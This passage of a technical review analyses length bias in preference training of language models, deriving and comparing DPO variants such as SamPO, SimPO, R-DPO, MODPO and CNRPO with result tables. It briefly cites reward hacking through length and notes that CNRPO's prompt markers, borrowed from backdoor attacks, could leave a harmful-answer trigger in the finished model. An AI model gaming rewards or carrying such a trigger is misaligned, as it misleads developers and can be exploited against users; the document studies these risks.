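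Summing log-ratios over tokens can still magnify a length gap in the data. If an update raises every token's log-ratio by the same small amount δ, the margin changes by βδ times the difference in length (chosen minus rejected). This lowers the loss when the chosen response is longer and raises it when the chosen response is shorter. The two effects would roughly cancel if chosen and rejected responses were equally long on average, but chosen responses in HH and TL;DR tend to be longer, so the net push on log-ratios is upwards.

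Lu and colleagues tested the influence of length using two sets of 27,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. DPO raised the average from 49.7 to 51.0 on the set with longer chosen responses but lowered it to 40.6 on the set with shorter ones. Training on the set with shorter chosen responses reduced accuracy on one instruction-following test from 37% to 6%.

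### SamPO: equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues' fix, SamPO, sums the log-ratios of the same number of tokens from each response. If the chosen and rejected responses have T_w and T_l tokens, SamPO draws min(T_w, T_l) tokens at random from each. In the example, it keeps all 100 tokens of the chosen response and a random 100 of the rejected one. The expected sums are 6 and 4, so the expected margin is +0.2.

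On the set with shorter chosen responses, SamPO scored 49.7, so it avoided the collapse but did not improve on the starting model. This supports the view that token counts cause some of the damage, though a dataset in which the shorter response always wins is very unusual.

Each cell in the table shows the average output length in tokens, followed by a win rate, after training on a complete dataset. For the two larger models, this is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the share of comparisons won against GPT-4 after removing the estimated effect of length on the judge. For Pythia-2.8B, it is the ordinary win rate against the model before preference training. SimPO is the alternative fix described below.

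| Model and training data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B, UltraFeedback | 262 / 10.0 | 372 / 15.0 | 336 / 7.8 | 339 / 17.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 / 22.9 | 422 / 23.2 | 375 / 31.3 | 375 / 32.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, HH | – | 250 / 74.5 | 15 / 78.9 | 113 / 82.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B, TL;DR | – | 54 / 61.0 | 32 / 33.3 | 70 / 65.7 |

SamPO had a higher win rate than DPO in every row, but its effect on length was less consistent. On HH, its answers were less than half as long as DPO's, which averaged 250 tokens and might have been longer without the 256-token limit. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not write longer answers even under DPO, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the extensive preference training it had already received.

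DPO lengthened Tulu2-13B's average answer by 110 tokens, and SamPO lengthened it by 77. If SamPO fully removes the effect of counting more tokens in longer responses, that effect accounts for about 30% of DPO's increase, and most of the rest presumably comes from the preferences in the data.

Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios over each response and multiplying both averages by the mean of the two lengths. With this version, Tulu2-13B produced shorter answers than with SamPO, at 283 tokens, but its length-controlled win rate was only 14.5%. They argue that averaging hides useful variation among tokens. The scale of the margin also differs. The averaged version multiplies β times the difference in average log-ratios by the mean length, whereas SamPO, in expectation, multiplies it by the length of the shorter response.

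### SimPO: the average over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, take the average in a different way and drop the reference policy. The reward is β times the average log-probability of a response's tokens, and the loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where y_w is the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, |y| the number of tokens and γ a margin by which the chosen response should win.

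Without the reference policy, the loss needs to average log-probabilities over tokens. Log-probabilities are negative, so a long response has a very low total. Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2, and a rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −360 and −100. If the rejected response stays the same, training on totals has to raise the chosen response's average above −0.33 to rank it higher, which takes the typical token probability from 30% to about 72%. Training on averages only has to raise it to about 37%, ignoring γ. Meng and colleagues found that training on totals led to long, repetitive text and cut Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%. In most cases, averaging shortened the outputs, by up to 25%.

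DPO largely avoids this problem because it compares each response's log-probability with the reference policy's, which is also lower for longer text. Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability under the trained model was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Yet DPO's outputs were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter, so this correlation is a poor predictor of output length.

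SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' main settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. SimPO's weak results with Tulu2-13B in Lu and colleagues' tests may be due to the choice of hyperparameters, since it needs different values of β and γ for different models. Averaging over tokens doesn't guarantee shorter answers either. Gemma-2-9B's answers were 17% longer after SimPO than before it, because changing how the loss counts tokens does not change which responses are labelled as better.

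### Length bias in newer reward models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys ways that models earn high rewards without doing what developers want. It describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common of these. It also reports a strong length bias in reward models that score individual steps of reasoning.

However, some recent reward models favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five open reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model had to score a correct solution above an incorrect one. A reward model with no length bias should be about equally accurate whether the correct solution is concise or verbose.

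| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is concise | Accuracy when it is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favours long solutions so strongly that it does no better than chance when the correct one is concise. The four newer models are all more accurate when the correct solution is concise. This may not carry over to open-ended questions, and concise solutions may score higher only because text padded to two or three times its length reads badly. Still, applying a standard length penalty to one of the newer models could make its bias worse.

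### When a longer answer is better

Length is only partly a confound. Answering a request for a recipe or a proof takes more words than answering a yes-or-no question, and some prompts specify a minimum length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length can be legitimate because longer answers may contain more information.

One of their experiments supports this. On WebGPT, sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The model trained on the length-only reward wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56% of comparisons. The judge's preference for length cannot explain its higher win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the easiest way to write more was to be more descriptive.

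Preference training can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on HH, its answers averaged 15 tokens and often left out necessary content. For example, the model answered just "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred response offered to provide some links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's in 79% of cases, so the win rate did not reveal the problem.

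Averaging can cause this kind of loss because it does not reward additional useful content. Adding a worked example to an answer leaves SimPO's reward unchanged if the average log-probability stays the same. The gap of 3.9 tokens in HH reflects both a preference for long answers and a preference for the information in them.

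## Subtracting length as a second objective

SamPO and SimPO change how the loss counts tokens, but they leave any preference for long answers in the labels. Another approach subtracts a penalty for every token from the reward, and the algebra behind DPO turns the penalty into one extra term in the loss. Park and colleagues derived this loss, which is usually called R-DPO.

### Deriving the offset

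Let n(x, y) be a score for any property that the developer wants less of, such as the number of tokens in response y. The training objective becomes

E[r(x, y) − α · n(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where α is the price of one unit of n. This is the objective behind DPO with r − αn in place of r, so the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − α · n(x, y))/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

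r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α · n(x, y) + β log Z(x).

The labels still follow r, because the annotators know nothing of the penalty. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z(x) as before and leaves the loss

−log σ( m + α[n(chosen) − n(rejected)] ),

where m is the usual DPO margin. The added term is called the offset. With n equal to the token count, this is R-DPO.

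The plus sign can look wrong for a penalty. Suppose that a share q of the labels on a pair favours response A over response B. Training settles where the margin and the offset together equal the log-odds of q, so A's target margin over B is

log(q/(1 − q)) − α[n(A) − n(B)].

A's margin shrinks as A gets longer. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives the offset a minus sign, which would make the policy favour long answers even more than the labels do.

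Suppose a comparison has a margin of 0.5 and its two responses differ by 100 tokens. With α = 0.01, the offset is 1 or −1, depending on which response is longer.

| Case | Value inside σ | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| No offset | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| The annotator chose the longer response | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| The annotator chose the shorter response | −0.5 | 0.62 |

Comparisons won by the shorter response have 3.4 times the weight of those won by the longer response. Implementers can use this to check the sign.

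Park and colleagues interpret the offset as a separate learning rate for each comparison. That describes a single training step well, but over a whole run the offset changes the target that each pair's margin approaches, not just how fast the margin approaches it, as a learning rate would.

The effect of α on the policy also depends on β. In the formula for π*, each additional token multiplies a response's probability by exp(−α/β), before normalisation. With α = 0.01, this factor is 0.98 at β = 0.5, 0.90 at β = 0.1 and 0.82 at β = 0.05. The penalty is therefore strongest when β is small, which is also when DPO lengthens answers most.

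### Two readings of α

In the derivation above, r contains everything the annotators like, including any preference for length, but the developer chooses to maximise r − αn instead. On this reading, α is the developer's choice, so no dataset could show that its value is mistaken. A developer who pays for every generated token might set it high.

The second reading starts from the labels. Suppose that annotators choose according to r* + αn, where r* is the preference to be learned and αn is a bonus for length. The developer wants the policy π* that is optimal for r* alone, which satisfies r* = β log[π*/π_ref] + β log Z. Adding αn to both sides and using the Bradley-Terry model gives the same loss as before, but α now describes the annotators, so the developer can get it wrong. If the true bonus is α₀ per token and the developer uses α, the trained policy is optimal for r* − (α − α₀)n. Too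 small a value leaves part of the bonus in place, and too large a value adds a length penalty that is not part of r*.

In the earlier confounded pair, careful readers prefer the longer answer 40% of the time, but 58% of the labels favour it. If the answers differ by 100 tokens, setting α to 0.0073 moves the target margin from 0.32 to the correct value of −0.41, while setting it to 0.01 overshoots to −0.68.

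That value would not suit every pair with the same gap in length. The second reading assumes that length adds the same bonus to every judgement. In the mixture model behind this example, 30% of the labels go to the longer answer regardless of quality, and the offset needed to undo that depends on the true preference. That offset is 1.67 if careful readers prefer the longer answer 10% of the time, and 0.39 if they prefer it 90% of the time.

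### Whether the length bonus can be estimated

Comparisons alone cannot determine α, however many there are. Two developers who assume α = 0 and α = 0.01 can fit the labels equally well, because the policy's margin adjusts to compensate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. Whatever function goes into the offset, the implicit reward minus that function can still represent every possible reward, up to a constant for each prompt. With enough data and a flexible model, the two developers would therefore get different policies with the same loss on held-out comparisons, so cross-validation cannot be used to choose α here either.

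*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, distinguishes static properties of a competitor from dynamic ones, which vary between contests. Home advantage in sport is dynamic. If the same teams meet at both grounds, the results separate the advantage from the teams' strength. A static property never varies, so the model can absorb it into the competitor's score, and estimating its effect requires a further constraint. The length of a given response is static.

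Chatbot leaderboards avoid the difficulty by assuming that each language model has one overall strength. Because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, a regression can then separate the effect of length from the model's strength, much as sports ratings separate home advantage from a team's strength. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a Bradley-Terry regression with added terms for style, and length had more influence than any other style feature. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the length and the instruction, then drops the length term to compute the length-controlled win rate.

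These regressions measure associations, so if a model writes more on the questions it knows most about, they attribute the effect of its knowledge to length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the method to a French leaderboard, therefore warns against reading the remaining model score as pure skill. The correction can also be incomplete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the instructed length of its answers changed.

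The simplest way to estimate α from a preference dataset is to regress the labels on the difference in length alone. If the effect is weak, the coefficient is roughly the average gap in length between chosen and rejected responses, divided by the variance of length among responses to the same prompt. Under the earlier approximation for how much DPO lengthens answers, this is also the α at which average length stops rising. Using this α removes the whole association between length and the labels, including any part that exists because longer answers are better.

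Suppose the better answer in a dataset is always 100 tokens longer, and 70% of labels favour it. The resulting log-odds of 0.85 could come entirely from quality (α = 0), entirely from length bias (α = 0.0085), or from any mixture. Setting α to 0.0085 would teach the policy that the better answers have no advantage.

An experiment that changes only length can help. *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes close to this with legal tasks. Annotators, many of them practising lawyers, compared answers constructed to differ in quality and preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. Because better answers tended to be longer, the researchers regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which one was longer, and asked returning annotators to judge 300 matched comparisons. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the better answers' original advantage over chance.

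That estimate assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes. But a weak answer may well gain some substance as it gets longer. *JudgmentBench* also doesn't call the whole 66% a bias, because good legal work often needs space for edge cases and detailed reasoning. So even a direct experiment on length doesn't establish how much of the length effect a developer should subtract.

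### The same loss with several objectives

Zhou and colleagues had arrived at the same kind of loss in 2023 while working on a different problem. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), trains policies that balance several goals, such as being helpful and being harmless. With two goals, the developer wants the best policy for

w · r(x, y) + (1 − w) · s(x, y),

where the comparisons reflect only r, a separate reward model supplies s, and w lies between 0 and 1. For the best policy, this weighted sum equals β log[π*/π_ref] + β log Z. Solving for r and using the Bradley-Terry model gives the MODPO loss:

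−log σ( (1/w) · ( m − (1 − w)[s(chosen) − s(rejected)] ) ).

The offset has a minus sign because the developer wants s, so a response that scores well on s should receive a larger margin than the labels on r alone would give it. With more than two goals, the offset is the sum of the weighted differences for every goal except r.

For an unwanted property, s = −n, and the expression inside σ becomes m/w + [(1 − w)/w] · [n(chosen) − n(rejected)]. This gives the R-DPO loss with α = (1 − w)/w and β/w in place of β. An α of 0.01 corresponds to a weight of about 0.99 on the annotators' preference and 0.01 on brevity. Zhou and colleagues' published code includes a script that reproduces the R-DPO summarisation experiments as a simplified case of MODPO.

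Zhou and colleagues show that if coin flips decide every label, the policy optimises only the score in the offset. With a length offset, the target margin for A over B is then −α[n(A) − n(B)], so the policy learns only to write shorter responses.

The experiments used first-generation Llama models with 7 billion parameters. For safety, the models were trained on 10,000 comparisons from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the weight varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. With simulated annotators, MODPO traded one goal against the other at least as well as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and training each model took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8. It also did better than mixing the two datasets and weighting their DPO losses. In a second task, which was to answer questions from a supplied text, some models with a low weight on overall preference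 learned to copy whole passages, an easy way to avoid factual errors and omissions.

The loss is the same whether the developer is trading off two goals or removing a confound, but the problems differ. MODPO assumes that the labels for one goal are unaffected by the other, which is plausible when they come from separate datasets, whereas a confound is already in the labels. There is also no single correct weight between helpfulness and harmlessness, so Zhou and colleagues train a range of models, called a front, to let different users pick different balances. Under the second reading of α, only one value removes the confound, and any other value corrects too little or too much.

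The third difference is in evaluation. When a developer trades off two goals, they can score the policy on both and see the trade-off. When a developer removes a length bonus, a fall in average length shows only that the penalty made responses shorter. Checking whether the policy moved closer to r* requires a judge who does not share the annotators' bias.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that methods like MODPO cannot recover the full set of best trade-offs. This matters less here, because a developer correcting a confound needs only one policy. However, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not combine as a weighted sum, and the second reading depends on the confound and the intended reward combining that way.

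### What R-DPO achieved

Park and colleagues trained penalised versions of the Pythia-2.8B models described earlier, again on HH and TL;DR, and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate, which rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR. With 256 answers per model, a difference between two models has to reach about 7 percentage points to be significant at the 90% level the researchers used, so real effects of several points could have gone undetected. Since GPT-4 favours long answers, shorter answers with the same win rate may be better than the longer ones.

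The larger gains come from comparing models whose answers have the same average length. Penalised models with β = 0.05 wrote answers about as long as those from models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were higher by nearly 20% on HH and nearly 15% on TL;DR. These comparisons change β as well as the penalty. A β of 0.5 keeps answers short by holding the policy close to the reference policy, which also stops it learning much about quality. This is good evidence that a length penalty controls length with less loss in win rate than a large β, but it does not mean that adding the penalty to an existing DPO run will raise the win rate by 20%.

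The KL divergence from the reference policy supports this interpretation. At matched length, the penalised models had moved significantly further from the reference policy than the models with β = 0.5, and length and KL divergence were only weakly correlated across all the runs. Park and colleagues conclude that length explains only part of what the policy learns. *Reward Bias Substitution* stresses that longer sequences accumulate disproportionately more KL divergence. Both findings can hold because divergence adds up over tokens, and a short answer can still diverge a lot if the policy has changed each token's probabilities enough.

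In the two-pass run on HH described earlier, the penalised model ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The paper gives α as 0.1 for this run, ten times the largest value in its main HH experiments. If that value is correct, a gap of 100 tokens produces an offset of 10, and comparisons in which a much longer answer won have almost no influence on training.

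The paper is unclear about α elsewhere too. For TL;DR, it gives α as 0.02 and 0.05 in some places and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another. It also mentions results for a β of 0.01, which is not among the values tested. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to search for suitable settings.

The penalty also did not remove the link between length and the implicit reward. Strong penalties made the correlation negative on the dataset's responses, as the offset is designed to do, but on the policy's own answers the implicit reward still rose with length at every α tested. That rise is weak evidence of a remaining bias, because some of it would occur in any trained policy, for the reason given earlier. However, the penalised models' answers were still slightly longer than the starting model's.

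A small test on a different model gave a much weaker result. When Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, was trained on UltraFeedback, setting α = 0.05 reduced average length from 276 tokens to 269 and changed the MT-Bench score from 6.48 to 6.50.

### Repeated rounds of training

Length is harder to control when training continues for several rounds on the policy's own answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. In the second and third, the latest policy became the reference policy and wrote two answers to each prompt, and a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one. If the reward r stayed the same and each round reached its optimum, the policy after T rounds would be proportional to π_ref · exp(T(r − αn)/β), where π_ref is the original model and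 αn is the length penalty. Any length bonus in the reward therefore accumulates over the rounds, as does the penalty.

The researchers left out the penalty in the first round because the answers were about as long as the leading models' answers. They used α = 0.02 afterwards. The two AlpacaEval 2 columns show win rates against an early GPT-4 Turbo model. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult user queries.

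| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO, first-round data only | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers grew to almost three times the length of GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition, while penalised answers stayed at about GPT-4's length. The unpenalised model's raw win rate was 7 points higher, but the penalised model did better on the other three measures. Both models did worse on Arena-Hard than the model from a single round, so some of the progress on AlpacaEval did not carry over to harder questions. The penalised model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems also fell from 72.0% before training to 65.8%. Liu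 and colleagues give no matching figure for training without the penalty, so the repeated training itself could be the cause.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports less success with a similar procedure. R-DPO reduced the average length of answers only from 1,709 to 1,613. The paper also reports that subtracting α times the length from the reward model's scores before choosing the better answer often failed. This penalty affects only pairs whose winner it reverses, whereas R-DPO's offset changes the target for every pair with unequal lengths.

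### One price for every prompt

R-DPO applies the same penalty per token for every prompt. At α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.1 larger for a 110-token answer than for a 100-token one, and 2 larger for a 2,200-token answer than for a 2,000-token one, though the difference in length is 10% in both cases. In a dataset that mixes brief questions with requests for essays, the essays therefore receive most of the correction.

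This makes α hard to carry over from one dataset to another. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) used a validation set to select α = 0.003 for its R-DPO baseline. That is less than a sixth of Liu and colleagues' value and a seventeenth of the value in the Phi-2 test. Under the second reading, the right value could be zero or negative for newer reward models that already favour concise answers.

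The derivation still holds if the length penalty α and the length measure n depend on the prompt, because the Bradley-Terry model only compares responses to the same prompt. For example, dividing each token count by the average for that prompt would make α a penalty on relative length. Subtracting the average would change nothing, because the average cancels between the two responses.

A linear penalty also counts every extra token equally against an answer. However, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when models were trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, accuracy in many cases rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. Among the methods it compares, Adaptive Length Penalty sets the penalty's strength for each prompt from the model's accuracy on it, and another method penalises length only in correct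 answers. Both need answers that a program can check, which most preference datasets lack.

Some later versions of DPO adapt to each pair without an explicit length penalty. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes LD-DPO, which gives less weight to the tokens in the longer response that extend past the length of the shorter one. LD-DPO's answers were 10–40% shorter than DPO's. Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes this as adding an adaptive margin. The loss is SimPO's, with the fixed γ replaced by β times the difference in the reference policy's average log-probability between the two responses. These methods mainly correct the way DPO adds up tokens, so they have no setting that corresponds to the size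 of the annotators' length bonus.

All of them also use length as a stand-in for what readers dislike, though readers more often dislike padding than length itself. Liu and colleagues distinguish verbosity from length, and suggest training a separate reward model to recognise verbosity and using its score in the offset. The derivation allows this, because n can be any function of the prompt and response, including one learned from data.

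## Learning the confound as a biased policy

R-DPO can subtract length because a program can count tokens, but it has no similar count for harmfulness or flattery. In 2025, Afzali and colleagues proposed content-aware noise-resilient preference optimisation (CNRPO), which trains a model to show the confound and then uses that model's probabilities as the score to subtract. They presented it at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The conference page lists the work as *Bias-Resilient Preference Optimization*, which shortens the method's name to BRPO.

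### What the developer has to supply

CNRPO extends the mixture model of confounded labels to several confounds at once. With k of them, the observed probability is

q = (1 − ε₁ − … − ε_k)p* + ε₁p₁ + … + ε_k p_k,

with one probability p_i and one share of labels ε_i for each confound. Each label has a single cause in this model, so it does not describe an annotator who weighs quality, length and tone together on the same pair.

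For each confound, the method needs a separate set of examples, called auxiliary data, which can be much smaller than the main dataset but must not be affected by any other confound. Its labels follow the mixture (1 − λ_i)p* + λ_i p_i, with λ_i between 0 and 1. Afzali and colleagues acknowledge that such data may be unavailable or expensive, and that the method does little to correct a confound that nobody has identified.

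To use the method, the developer chooses a weight α_i for each confound, without needing to know the values of ε_i and λ_i. The recommended procedure is to start with a small α and raise it while monitoring both the confound and the general quality of the answers. This requires a measure of quality that is free of the confounds.

### Stage one: teaching the confound

To save memory, CNRPO trains a single model for all the confounds, instead of using DPO to train a separate model on each confound's auxiliary data. It adds a different marker to the prompt for each confound, such as a tag for longer responses. The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a model behaves normally until a secret phrase appears in the prompt.

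After this stage, the model should give ordinary answers to ordinary prompts and long answers to prompts with the length marker. Its probabilities on marked prompts then serve as the biased policy, written π_φ. Afzali and colleagues tested a length marker and a harmfulness marker with 30%, 40% and 50% biased examples, and report that the markers produced the intended behaviour.

However, the stage-one loss is computed only on marked prompts. A model could lower it just as well by becoming long-winded on every prompt, and any long-windedness on unmarked prompts would carry over into the policy the developer wants to correct. Adding unmarked comparisons with ordinary labels would discourage this.

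### Stage two: the loss and its optimum

The second stage trains on the main dataset. With one confound, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] + (γ − β + α) · H(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α · KL(π ‖ π_φ).

H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y|x), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The last term rewards distance from the biased policy. Writing out the entropy and the two divergences and collecting terms gives

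E[r + β log π_ref − α log π_φ − γ log π].

For a given prompt, this equals −γ · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant, where

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/γ) · π_φ(y|x)^(−α/γ) · exp(r(x, y)/γ) / Z(x).

The best policy is therefore π*, as long as γ is positive. In the appendix, the line before this formula has a plus sign in front of (α/γ) log π_φ, which would draw the policy towards the confound. The formula and the loss have the correct sign, so the error is harmless.

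Solving for r and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model removes Z(x), as in DPO. Let h be a policy's log-odds for a comparison, log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)]. The loss is

−log σ( γ · h_π(x) − β · h_ref(x) + α · h_π(x + t) ),

where x + t is the prompt with its marker. Several confounds add one such final term each. If γ = β and α = 0, this is the DPO loss.

The final term is an offset that works as in R-DPO, with the marked model's log-odds in place of the difference in length.

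CNRPO stops gradients from flowing through the offset. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making the marked policy agree with the labels, without improving the unmarked one. The offset can still change during training, because the two policies share all their parameters. The derivation assumes a fixed π_φ, which a developer could ensure by computing the marked log-odds once, before stage two, and storing them.

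Stage two also has no term that trains away the marked behaviour, so the finished model may still write long or harmful answers whenever the marker appears in a prompt. This hardly matters for length, but a marker for harmful answers would be a backdoor that anyone who learned it could use. Afzali and colleagues warn that others could use CNRPO to strip safety from a model, but they don't discuss the markers left in the finished model or describe a step to remove them.

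### How much of the reference policy remains

The effect of the three constants is easier to see after writing the biased policy's log-ratio to the reference policy as b(x, y) = log[π_φ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. By DPO's own argument, b is a reward for whatever the auxiliary data taught, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. In terms of b, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^((β − α)/γ) · exp((r(x, y) − α · b(x, y))/γ) / Z(x).

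This matches the R-DPO optimum, with b replacing the token count and γ replacing β, except for the exponent on the reference policy. That exponent is always 1 in R-DPO, but here it is 1 only if β = γ + α, which no published setting satisfies.

| Experiment | β | α | γ | Exponent on the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Harmfulness | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
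| Both (taking α as 0.1 for each) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In the length experiment, the original formula raises the reference policy to the power 2.5 and the biased policy to the power −2.25. Where the two policies agree, these nearly cancel, leaving a power of only 0.25. They agree on nonsense, for example, because both give it very low probability. If both make a sensible answer a million times more likely than a garbled one, the formula reduces that ratio to about 32. The reward then has to keep the policy fluent, but the comparisons contain few garbled responses from which to learn such a reward. Real training starts from a fluent model and stops long before the optimum, which limits the damage.

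The exponent also affects length directly. Suppose each extra token lowers a response's log-probability under the reference policy by 1, multiplying its probability by 0.37. An exponent of 0.25 changes this factor to 0.78, so longer answers become more probable before the correction has any effect. To make answers shorter overall, the marked model must raise the log-probability of longer responses by more than a third per extra token. An exponent of 1.5 changes the factor to 0.22, which favours short answers even if the biased policy has learned nothing about length.

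The paper doesn't report a run with α = 0 and the same β and γ, which would have separated this effect from that of the biased policy. Its baselines all use β = 0.5 in the usual way, so they differ from CNRPO in how they treat the reference policy as well as in the offset.

### Subtracting part of the true preference

Auxiliary labels partly follow the intended preference, so the biased policy learns some of that preference, and stage two subtracts it along with the confound. The earlier example, in which 30% of the labels follow length, shows how serious this can be. Suppose half of the auxiliary labels follow length and half follow careful reading, stage one uses β = 0.5, and the marked model fits its labels exactly. With α = 0.45, the offset on a pair is 0.9 times the log-odds of the auxiliary labels.

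| True probability that the longer answer is preferred | True reward gap | Offset needed | Offset from the biased policy | Reward gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 1.67 | 0.18 | −0.71 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.73 | 0.76 | −0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.39 | 2.65 | −0.06 |

The reward gap is the longer answer's reward minus the shorter one's. The correction is almost exactly right for the pair on which 40% of careful readers prefer the longer answer. But as the longer answer gets better, the needed offset falls while the offset from the biased policy rises, so the shorter answer gets the higher reward in every row, including the one where 90% of careful readers prefer the longer answer.

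CNRPO also makes the reward gap less accurate for pairs of equal length. If 90% of careful readers prefer one of the answers and the confound splits evenly between them, the labels imply a reward gap of 1.27, below the true gap of 2.20. CNRPO lowers it further, to 0.50.

The right α also depends on the unknown λ. If only 40% of the auxiliary labels followed length, correcting the pair in the second row would require an α of 0.63. That is larger than β, so the exponent on the reference policy would be negative and the optimum would favour text to which the reference policy assigns low probability.

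Auxiliary labels that depended only on the confound would remove the problem, because the offset would no longer vary with the true preference. For length, a developer could produce such labels by counting tokens, but could then skip stage one and put the count directly into R-DPO's offset. A biased policy is more useful for confounds that have no formula, but it is much harder to be sure that the auxiliary labels for those confounds depend on nothing else.

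### The theorem on divergence

Afzali and colleagues give a theoretical reason why moving away from the biased policy should change the confound and little else. They describe a response as a list of aspects, where A₁ is the confound, and assume that the aspects are statistically independent under both policies. The divergence KL(π ‖ π_φ) is then a sum with one term per aspect.

Let f be the policy's distribution over one aspect and f_φ the biased policy's. A small change δf in the policy's distribution changes that aspect's term by

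∫ δf · log(f/f_φ).

If the marker affects only the confound, f and f_φ are nearly equal for every other aspect. The logarithm is then close to zero for those aspects, so changing them slightly has almost no effect on the divergence. The quickest way to increase the divergence is therefore to change A₁.

Treating length as independent of useful content is a poor assumption. Suppose that the reference policy writes long and short answers equally often, and that 80% of the long answers but only 20% of the short ones contain a worked example. The reference policy then includes an example in 50% of its answers. A biased policy that writes long answers 90% of the time includes one in 74%, while a policy equally biased towards short answers, which writes long ones 10% of the time, includes one in only 26%. Moving away from long answers therefore also removes useful content.

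If the auxiliary data contain the true preference, the other assumption fails, because the marked model then differs from the unmarked one in quality as well as in the confound. Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem describes only the direction of a small step. The intended preference does not appear in the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the policy to stop there.

### A test with twenty actions

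The first experiment replaces language with a choice among 20 actions. The intended reward is highest for action 1 and falls by a factor of e with each later action. The biased reward ranks the actions in the opposite order. Afzali and colleagues found that policies trained by CNRPO ended up much closer to the optimal policy than those trained by DPO when the share of biased labels was high, and about as close when it was low.

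Their formulas give the best action an intended reward of only 0.23, and 17 of the 20 actions have rewards below 0.02. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards, unbiased annotators prefer the best action to the worst only 56% of the time, and biased annotators prefer it 35% of the time. Once more than about 27% of the labels are biased, most comparisons of these two actions favour the worst, so DPO should fail at high levels of bias.

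The test is easy for CNRPO because the biased policy's ranking is the reverse of the correct one, so any move away from the biased policy is a move towards the correct policy. Ranking responses by length, however, does not simply reverse their ranking by quality.

### Results on length

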